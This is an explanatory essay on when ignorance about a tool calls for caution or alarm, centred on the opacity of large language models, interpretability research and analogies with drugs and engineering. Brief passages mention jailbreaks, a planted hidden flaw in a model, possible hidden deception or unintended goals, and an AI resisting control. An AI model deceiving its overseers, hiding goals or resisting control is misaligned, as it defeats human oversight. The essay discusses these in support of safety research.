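# Using tools nobody fully understands: when to be cautious and when to be alarmed

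## What caution and alarm mean, and why the question arises

People often use things before anyone can explain how they work. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody has found, and engineers built steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat. In many cases this ignorance calls only for care in use, but in others it is a reason to stop. Telling the two apart is an old problem in medicine and engineering. It now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) because the developers of the most capable AI systems cannot say in any detail why those systems do what they do.

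AI researchers had a well-known argument about this in December 2017 at NeurIPS (then called NIPS), a large annual conference on machine learning. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn skills from data instead of following hand-written rules. The conference gave its test-of-time award to Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Recht for a 2007 paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi told his colleagues that machine learning had become "alchemy".

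Rahimi's complaint was that machine learning had many techniques that worked and very few explanations of why. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, a news report on the exchange, he credited the alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and it took the scientific revolution to clear away two thousand years of alchemical theory. In a follow-up post, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht said that they admired batch normalisation, a widely used aid to training, but did not understand it. They also pointed to cases in which changing the order in which a computer added up numbers led training to a very different result. A third example, which they had offered on stage as another sign of instability, turned out to be a software bug. A rounding procedure had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1,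 and the program was dividing by zero. That correction arguably helps their case, since two experts had mistaken a bug for a property of the method.

Rahimi's complaint also depended on how people used the methods. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing, "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine." But for health care and public debate, he wanted systems based on verifiable knowledge.

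Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, answered the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* he called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that practice nearly always comes before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. His explanation was that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. LeCun wrote that using only the methods that theory covers is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere. His example was that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well in many situations, because nobody could prove that training them would settle on a good solution.

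Rahimi and LeCun were soon fairly close on research practice. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods matter and fix immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what experts had come to know by feel. He and Recht added in their post that they were not asking the field to slow down. LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks would always exist, since physics has no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity either. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, partly supported each side. It argued that forbidding algorithms nobody can yet analyse would be a mistake, but that researchers who want a broader understanding, and not just a working solution, do well to start with what they can analyse.

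Nobody in this exchange proposed to stop anything. The remark about health care got less attention than the word "alchemy", but it matters more. LeCun's history supports continuing with inventions that nobody can explain, but it shows only that practice came before theory, not that the practice was safe. Steam boilers exploded and killed people. Working without theory is more dangerous for a pilot than for a telescope-maker, who risks a blurred image. LeCun also lists only inventions that succeeded. People tried to make gold without a sound theory too, and no later theory supported their attempts. A reader who knows only that a technique works and that nobody knows why cannot tell from LeCun's examples which kind of case it is.

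Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, criticized the same comparison on different grounds in a 2023 interview with the news site VentureBeat. He said older engineering was based on natural science, so a dam builder knows the basic dynamics whatever the dam's size. The history is shaky (LeCun's steam engine is a fair counterexample), but the point about size deserves an answer. AI developers do have something like the dam builder's rule. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen describes "scaling laws", regularities that let developers forecast a model's average error before they pay for a larger training run. But he finds no comparable rule for when a model will stay reliable on inputs unlike those in its training.

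Theory has not caught up since 2017. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, and they tell the story of steam engines and aeroplanes much as LeCun does. But they call present understanding "primitive", say that theory plays little part in daily practice, and suspect that the mysteries are deeper now than they were ten or twenty years ago.

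### Mechanism and opacity

A mechanism consists of the parts and steps by which a thing produces its effect. Many philosophers accept the slightly fuller definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in which the parts, what they do and how they are organised together account for some phenomenon. Its example is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. Knowing these steps, rather than only that the planet is warm, makes it possible to predict what more carbon dioxide will do.

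Knowing how something works means knowing how it produces a particular effect. A chemist may know how a drug lowers a fever but not how it causes a rash, so "nobody knows how it works" is usually too broad to act on.

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that an element can be a step between input and output, and that it is relevant if someone could cite it to explain a later step or the final result. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the thing, so a microwave oven is opaque to most of its owners but not to the engineer who designed it.

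Humphreys adds a stronger notion, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant steps a person could not come to know, given human nature. He had in mind computer simulations, which run too many calculations for any human to follow. Zednik reads "could not" as a practical limit set by time, money and computing power, so better tools could reduce it.

Under Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to anyone who does not know *all* of its relevant steps. Almost everyone sensibly uses things that are opaque to them in this sense, such as lifts, so opacity alone cannot be a sufficient reason to stop using something.

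### Caution and alarm

Caution means using or developing a tool under limits, tests and monitoring, and continuing unless a problem appears. Alarm means treating ignorance about the tool as a reason to stop, or to withhold it, until someone has shown that it is safe. Moving from caution to alarm shifts the burden of proof from the critic, who has to find a problem, to the person who wants to use the tool, who has to provide evidence that it is safe.

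The difference matters most when nobody has good evidence either way, which is the usual situation with a new tool. A cautious policy lets people keep using the tool with monitoring in place, while an alarmed policy stops its use. Two people could agree on every known fact about the tool and still choose different policies, because they disagree about what should happen when there isn't enough evidence.

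In ordinary speech "alarm" is a feeling, and it is a poor guide to which policy a person is following. Suppose a man finds an unlabelled bottle of clear liquid under the kitchen sink. It is probably distilled water for the iron, and he isn't afraid of it, but he doesn't pour it into the kettle. He puts it aside until someone can tell him what it is, and if nobody can, he throws it out. He is calm, yet he is following the policy of alarm as defined above. His neighbour may flinch every time she lights her gas oven and still cook with it every evening, with a detector on the wall. She feels alarm but follows the policy of caution. Calling someone an alarmist, or complacent, usually describes how anxious they are, not whether they put the burden of proof in the right place.

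### How people make a large language model

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, and most of the current argument about opaque tools concerns such models. To make one, engineers choose four things, which Simon and colleagues list as the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The architecture is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of these or more, and they start at random values. The data is an enormous body of text. In the first stage, pre-training, the task is to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. The learning rule then corrects the parameters a little at a time:

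$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ is all the parameters together, and $L$ measures how wrong the predictions are. $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters the opposite way, in a small step whose size is set by $\eta$. A computer repeats this a vast number of times. In a second stage, called post-training, developers adjust the parameters further, using examples of instructions and good answers, and a reward for the kinds of answer that human raters prefer.

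Nobody decides what a particular parameter should be. Zednik notes that developers choose the kind of system, the learning method and the material it learns from, and that training then sets the parameter values and so determines how the system solves its problems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with an ordinary app, which lets the user tip the driver because a programmer wrote that in. He borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made much the same point in a 2023 talk reported by VentureBeat: "what we build is a process which builds the thing."

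The model's developers can read every parameter and record every intermediate calculation, so Simon and colleagues say that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. By "opacity" they mean that something is hidden. The model is still opaque in Humphreys's sense, because a reader can't tell from a complete list of billions of numbers which ones matter for a given answer, or why.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Nguyen describes the most ambitious version as an attempt to match the network's components, and the interactions between them, to the behaviour they produce. A researcher who had such a match could correct something like a false belief in the model, or trace an invented fact to its source. This is difficult because what a network has learned is often spread across parameters. Several explanations may also fit the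 same behaviour equally well, and researchers often propose them after seeing the behaviour rather than using them to predict it.

The stakes change when an AI system works as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps and acting through software tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may have taken twenty actions by the time anyone looks. Nguyen worries that the complexity of such behaviour comes on top of the opacity of the network itself.

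He also asks why people call this field alchemy but don't say the same of medicine, which also has gaps in its explanations. He answers partly that a biologist can usually say which level a question belongs to, such as the cell, whereas a puzzling output from a neural network might come from single units, whole layers, the training data or some mixture. He adds that testing in aeronautics supplements a theory that already constrains what the aircraft can do, while testing in AI takes the place of theory. The contrast is perhaps less sharp than he makes it, since clinical trials also take the place of theory when a drug's mechanism is unknown. But where people rely so heavily on testing, it matters a good deal what the testers tried and what would happen if they missed something.

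### The questions to ask of a tool

Someone judging a poorly understood tool, whether a drug, an engine or an AI agent, has to answer six questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What do people not understand about it, and which people? A gap in the user's knowledge matters less if the maker or an inspector can fill it.
2. How has it performed so far, and under what conditions? A good record can justify use without a theory, but only against the kinds of failure that would have shown up in it.
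3. Does the next use resemble the past ones? Without a mechanism it is hard to say which changes in conditions are harmless.
4. How bad could a failure be? People can learn from a loss they recover from, and not from one that leaves no chance of recovery.
5. Would anyone notice a failure, and could they stop it in time? Monitoring protects nobody if the harm is complete before a person can act.
6. Which response fits, and what finding would change it? There are many positions between free use and a ban, and whoever picks one should be able to say what evidence would move them to another.

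## State what is not understood, and by whom

Someone who says "nobody knows how it works" is making a claim about people and a claim about what knowledge is missing, and either can be wrong. Often somebody does know, or the missing knowledge matters little to the decision.

### Who lacks the knowledge

Suppose a bank's computer rejects a credit card application and the applicant asks why. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, separates cases that look the same to the applicant. In what he calls shallow opacity, the bank could find out the reason but doesn't tell the applicant. In standard or "black box" opacity, the system learned its rule from data, and the bank's own analysts can't explain the result either. He reserves "deep opacity" for systems that no analyst could explain even after the best efforts. A regulator can fix shallow opacity by requiring the bank to explain its decision,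 but this doesn't work when the bank's analysts can't explain it themselves.

Many products also depend on knowledge that no one person has. The engineer who programmed a washing machine's controller probably doesn't know what the door seal is made of, and the chemist who does has never seen the program. So anyone judging a tool should ask whether an expert knows what the user doesn't, whether many people each know a part, or whether nobody knows.

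Users' ignorance is by far the most common kind, and people underestimate their own. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zips and can openers, work. Next they wrote explanations of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next. They tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

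Participants claimed to understand mechanisms better before they tried to explain them than afterwards. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the illusion. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports the same illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. The studies tested whether feeling powerful makes the illusion worse, and it made little difference.

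People probably overestimate how well they understand a device partly because they confuse being able to operate it with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio behaves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people also mistake what they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

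People who say they would never use something they don't understand are therefore probably already doing so. This does them little harm, because they can usually find someone who understands it better. *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Keil, Stein and colleagues, 2008) describes adults as having a strong sense of who knows what, which they use to defer to the right experts. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) argues that scientists also have gaps in their understanding, and that science succeeds partly because they have learned to draw on what others understand.

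A user's ignorance rarely justifies alarm, and neither does knowledge spread over many people, because someone can usually still investigate a failure. If a washing machine floods the kitchen, somebody can trace the cause, and the same people could have tested the design for known faults before anyone bought it. A user who doesn't understand a tool needs a manual, an inspector or a right to an explanation. When knowledge is spread over many people, they need to talk to each other, since a fault can occur where their areas meet, in a connection that none of them understands.

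All of this assumes that some experts do understand the tool. In *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Ruthenis (2023) suspected that people outside the field picture a human programmer behind everything ChatGPT can do, though he admitted he had no hard data. If he was right, many people are calm about AI because they assume that someone understands how it works, as someone does with a washing machine.

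*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm, who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later conceded that it wasn't true.

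### Improving a tool that nobody understands

People can improve a tool even when nobody knows how it works. Maxime Derex and colleagues, who study cultural evolution, tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track. Each of the wheel's four spokes held a weight that participants could slide in or out. Only two things affected how long the wheel took to roll down. Weights close to the axle lowered the wheel's moment of inertia, which let it spin up faster, and an off-centre balance could give it a better start.

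The researchers arranged French university students in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and how well each had worked. Each student's pay depended on their own results and the next student's. After the five attempts, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first.

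Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. The average score on the ten questions did not improve, going from 4.60 to 4.47. In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and balance. Those who inherited a theory about just one of these did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. They also tried a narrower range of wheels, so the theory seems to have kept them from noticing the other factor.

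LeCun had argued from famous inventions that practice comes before theory. The wheel experiment is better evidence because the experimenters counted every chain, not only the successful ones. But not understanding the wheel carried little risk. A bad setting meant one slow run and perhaps a little lost money, everybody could see it at once, and the track never changed. The students' ignorance was also not shared by everyone, since a physicist could have explained the wheel to any of them.

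AI researchers often improve their designs in the same way, but they have no physicist to ask why the changes work. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, from the same supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, mentions SwiGLU, a small component of neural networks that researchers found by a kind of trial and error. The paper that introduced it did not explain why such designs work: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

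### What exactly is missing

Someone can know a lot about one aspect of a tool and very little about another, so it helps to ask separately whether they know how it is made, how it works inside, what it will do, and how it fails.

A baker knows how to make a sourdough starter from flour, water and a spoonful of yesterday's batch, and she knows it will raise a loaf by lunchtime. She may not know which yeasts and bacteria live in it, or what each of them contributes. A microbiologist could list every organism in the starter and still bake a dense loaf. Perhaps neither could say how the starter would behave in a kitchen at 35 degrees until one of them tried it.

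How a tool fails matters most in decisions about using it, and knowing its mechanism is valuable largely because it lets people work out failures they haven't yet seen. The baker can do without that knowledge because she has made hundreds of loaves and the worst result is a flat loaf.

Developers of large language models know best how to make them, since they wrote the training procedure, even if they can't explain every part of it. They also have some idea of what a model will do. The commenter 1a3orn, in the discussion under *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, pointed out that every language model that is good at chess had a lot of chess in its training data, and that developers can change a model's behaviour fairly predictably during training. But these are forecasts about broad skills, and nobody could have used them to predict that Grok 3, a model from Elon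 Musk's company xAI, would start calling itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July 2025, which its developers presumably did not plan.

People know even less about how models fail. Developers try to stop models from giving out dangerous information, and users look for "jailbreaks", prompts that trick models into giving it out anyway. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei says the number of possible jailbreaks is huge and people can discover one only by trying it. He adds that companies keep AI out of many safety-critical jobs because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour.

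How a model works inside can be explained at several levels. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend. Explaining it in terms of quantum fields would be accurate but useless to a mechanic. AI developers similarly know all of a model's arithmetic but lack an explanation at the level of the gears. Nanda makes the same point in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, when he calls neural networks "only kind of a black box".

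### What interpretability had established by late 2026

Interpretability researchers began by studying single neurons, the small units that make up a network. In image models, they found one neuron that responded to wheels and another to cars, and they could trace how the car neuron detected wheels in the lower part of the picture. This approach mostly failed in language models. A typical neuron responded to many unrelated words and ideas because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

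A technique called a sparse autoencoder partly untangled the jumble. It searches for combinations of neurons that act together and correspond to something a person would recognise, which researchers call features. Amodei's examples include features for hedging or hesitating, and for musical genres that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. When it amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so if he is right, the 30 million are at most about three per cent of the total.

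Circuits are groups of features that work in sequence. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates the "Texas" feature, which together with the "capital" feature activates the "Austin" feature. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand when Amodei wrote, and he expected a model to contain millions.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to read some of a model's intermediate steps as words. At each position in a text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another until the last version determines the next word. The researchers asked what would happen if someone nudged the list slightly at a middle layer, and which words the model would then become more likely to say, at that point or later.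 They averaged the answer over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the finished list at the same position or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Averaging removes what is specific to a single prompt and leaves the general tendency to say a word. To read a list, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step, which ranks words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for this kind of derivative.

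In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model only counted, but the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In another test, the model read some code, and the lens showed that it had registered a bug. When the researchers suppressed these word-like representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the readings alone because it suggests that the model uses what the lens finds.

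The authors call the lens an imperfect tool. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers its readings are mostly noise. Anthropic says in its summary of the work that these representations play no part in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although *J-Space*, an explanation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

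Nobody fully understood any large model by then, and earlier results give some reason to treat the newer ones as tentative. Nanda describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, so it looked as if they had replaced one fact with another. Later work showed that they had probably added new associations strong enough to override the old one. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. Nanda worries that a developer could believe it had removed knowledge of biological weapons from a model when it had only suppressed it.

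He also thinks researchers have overrated sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders sometimes produce odd concepts, such as words that start with E except "elephant", and in his team's experiments a much simpler statistical test was better at spotting harmful requests. They have had successes too. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic planted a hidden flaw in a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

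Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its models are doing. It quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a group at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety methods. He wrote that checking models for unintended goals was "starting to get really hard" and that the field would need new techniques, for instance from interpretability, to keep up.

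### How far the field has to go

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to being able to deal with AI's most serious problems. That guess dates from before the Jacobian lens. They compare the field's understanding of AI with what engineers understood about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Those engineers could say what every number in the program meant and predict what would happen if they changed one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the field has not achieved a thousandth of that understanding, though they say they did not calculate the figure.

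Many AI models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found strong activity inside one of them in places associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded when he saw the demonstration, but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in an ordinary five-line program.

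Nanda is more hopeful. He no longer aims for full understanding, but he thinks partial understanding is likely and worth having. AI researchers have advantages that neuroscientists lack, since they can record every number in a network and rerun it with a single change. To find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, they ask it about the baseball player Babe Ruth, make one part of the network behave as though the question had been about Jordan, and see whether the answer changes. Wiblin raised the worry that even if researchers understood 90 per cent of a model, deception could still be in the remaining 10. Nanda answered that no method of any kind will offer certainty, and that developers should combine several imperfect ones.

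The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, because neither thinks anyone can inspect a model and certify that it is honest. They disagree about how much partial knowledge is worth, which depends on what it is used for. It can be enough to repair a fault that someone has already noticed, as with 9.11. It is much weaker as proof that no dangerous fault exists, because an undiscovered fault would most likely be in the part nobody has examined. Yudkowsky and Soares treat that gap in understanding as one reason to stop building more capable systems.

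The argument under Ruthenis's post was about whether "we have no idea" is a fair description. A commenter whom Ruthenis addresses as Steven said that engineers can usually explain why bridges, planes and the Linux operating system behave as they do, but that often nobody can do the same for plant varieties, most drugs and trained AI models. He thought it would be a little misleading to tell the public that we have no idea how most drugs work, so he doubted the wording for AI as well.

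1a3orn argued that if understanding a process means being able to reduce it to a few labelled causes, then people don't understand the weather, the flow inside a jet engine or one another's brains, yet they live comfortably with all of these. They also don't need to be able to intervene at every point to stay in control. Nobody can redirect a rocket's exhaust after ignition, for example, but an engineer can change the rocket. Ruthenis called these solid points, but replied that many people are comfortable with AI partly because they assume that somebody fully understands it. He said that someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software would not be reassured to hear that it is as chaotic as the weather and as hard to read as a human brain. Another commenter thought that the disagreement was more about the message than the facts, and that turning "about as unpredictable as weather" into "no idea"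 was a stretch.

"No idea" was an overstatement in 2023 and is a bigger one now. But 1a3orn's examples don't separate knowing how a tool works in detail from knowing how it fails, and anyone judging the tool should. Engineers can't follow every swirl of air in a jet engine, but they know a lot about how engines fail because they have run them until they broke. Forecasters know how far ahead they can trust a forecast. Little is known about how AI models fail. Another commenter added that a drug harms only people who take it and a new plant variety won't resist attempts to control it, while an AI smarter than its makers might harm people who don't use it and might resist control.

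### Is this ignorance unprecedented?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He used this claim to argue for speeding up interpretability research, so it matters whether it is true.

Taken literally, Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is unprecedented in the history of technology is wrong. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody knew, and farmers bred crops for thousands of years before anyone had heard of a gene. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis but doesn't decide where each leaf goes. Selective breeding is a technology that fits this description rather well. In a footnote he lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development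 of the brain. Most of these are not technologies, so the list alone doesn't refute his claim.

Drugs are less like AI models than they seem. A chemist can draw a drug molecule atom by atom and make another exactly like it. Nobody understands what happens after the patient swallows it, so the mystery is mostly in the body, which no one designed. With an AI model, the mystery is in the product itself, as it is with a new variety of potato. The breeder selected the potato for its yield and can't say what else has changed, and Steven mentions that conventional breeding has occasionally produced plants that turned out to be toxic.

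A potato may turn out to be poisonous, but it won't turn out to have a new kind of ability. The makers of a large language model often can't list what it can do when they release it, and they sell it for an enormous range of tasks. Axios claims that leading companies have never before set up whole divisions to understand what they had already released. This is narrower than Amodei's claim and easier to defend, but it may still go too far, because drug companies do study how their medicines work, sometimes after sale. Large language models seem new in combining such a wide and uncertain range of abilities with workings that their own makers can't explain.

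Steven grouped AI with drugs and plant varieties. Ruthenis sensibly concluded that this should make people think AI is less safe than ordinary software, but doesn't show that it is as safe as a plant variety. Another commenter recalled that, to the extent anything eased people's fears about genetically modified crops, it was that farmers had been altering crops for thousands of years and this experience ruled out many of the dangers. Nobody could reassure the public that scientists understood every detail of the plants.

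## Ask what a record of success can show

Most trust in tools that nobody can explain comes from experience, as it did with the farmers and their crops. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended this kind of trust in an essay on AI in medicine. His opponents believed that doctors should not rely on a diagnostic program whose answers nobody can explain, even when it is more accurate than the alternatives.

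### Why a tested result can be worth more than a theory

London first asks where the demand for reasons comes from. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know enough about materials and loads to calculate this in advance. People have come to expect the same of every expert, but London argues that medicine has rarely met this standard. He cites Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than those who know only the theory.

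Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain long before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, although researchers still aren't sure why it helps.

London says that aspirin went unexplained for nearly a century, but that depends on what counts as an explanation. Bayer began selling the drug in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that help to cause pain, fever and swelling. In 1995 crystallographers published the atomic structure of the enzyme involved, disabled by a close chemical relative of aspirin, and this showed how the drug blocks the enzyme's channel. Sources date the explanation to 1971 or 1995 depending on which finding they mean. Vane's finding is the better answer to how aspirin relieves pain, so for that question the wait was 72 years rather than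 96.

London's more important point is that medical theories are often wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes. They thought that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed that this was false. A plausible theory also led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which harmed them needlessly. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many experts expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

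London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. Most of these failed drugs presumably had a reasonable theory behind them.

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows how. The result of a good trial therefore often deserves more confidence than the theory meant to explain it. If doctors insist on explanations, they will sometimes choose a less accurate diagnostic program over a more accurate one, and so miss more tumours and order more needless biopsies. London concludes that a general demand for explanation can harm patients. But he still thinks regulators should allow a program only for the particular task on which testers have confirmed its accuracy, using several sets of data and a comparison with ordinary care,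 and that someone should keep checking it afterwards.

*Putting explainable AI in context* reports two replies to London. Grote and Berens argue that a program that finds correlations without causes is dangerous and could weaken patients' trust in doctors. The usual example of the danger is a pneumonia model that misjudged asthma patients. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that developers could in principle replace any system that people can't explain with one they can follow. If she is right, patients don't have to choose between accuracy and explanation. But Doboszewski and Elder note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) that building such a model takes a good deal of specialist work. Researchers also disagree about whether it always performs as well.

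London's mastectomy argument gives good reason to trust the results of trials, but much less reason to trust something only because people have used it for years and it seems to work. Radical mastectomy had a theory behind it, but it also had decades of use and plenty of surgeons who could point to patients who had survived. It lacked a comparison with similar women who had a smaller operation.

### How many drugs nobody can explain

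According to the abstract of a 2012 study by Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, which Technology Networks reprints in *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes*, 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug acts), and up to 18 per cent lack a well-defined mechanism. These are the usual figures, and they are much lower than the "most drugs" that Steven, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion about AI, had put among the things that nobody can explain.

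*Identification and Validation of Carbonic Anhydrase II as the First Target* reports a check of these figures, which found fewer drugs with unknown targets than the researchers expected. Of 1,431 drugs approved somewhere in the world, 352, or about a quarter, had no target listed in the databases. A program that predicts targets from chemical similarity found them for 308 of these. The researchers could confirm most of those targets in papers already published, so someone had known them even though the compilers of the databases had not. That left 44 drugs, or 3 per cent of the total, with no predicted target.

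Even a known target doesn't fully explain how a drug works. Santos, Ursu and colleagues say in *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* that the literature often defines targets poorly, even for drugs already on sale. The explanation usually comes after the discovery. Sadri (2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents and found that researchers had discovered only 9.4 per cent of small-molecule drugs by testing compounds against a chosen target. The US Food and Drug Administration has also approved many drugs without a known mechanism, according to *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development*.

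Doctors prescribe some drugs when nobody can explain how they work, and many that researchers can explain only in part. The claim that nobody can explain how most drugs work is fair only if it includes the words "in full".

### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

Philosophers of science have turned the idea behind London's essay into a more general theory. It starts from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a tree through the window is justified in believing it is there, even without knowing how vision works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this view to computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medical AI.

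Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't do everything people want from them. Suppose the developers of an opaque program for detecting skin cancer add a second program to explain it, and the second program reports that the first relied on the size and colour of the mole. The doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque and may be wrong about the first. The doctor is no better off unless somebody has tested how well the second program describes the first.

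Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the theory in its broadest form. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and it is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. He adds that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a propensity, meaning how well the algorithm would perform over a suitable range of cases, including ones it hasn't yet been tried on. A program that always forecasts "dry" has an excellent record in the Atacama Desert, but it would often be wrong in a rainier place. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) applies the same restriction when it equates a user's chance of forming a true belief with the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations".

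Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán uses what he calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as a low error rate or a comparison of the program's forecasts with earlier patients' records. Others concern how well the program fits with established science, which experts must judge. He also counts what the wider community does, such as other researchers repeating the results or arguing about them.

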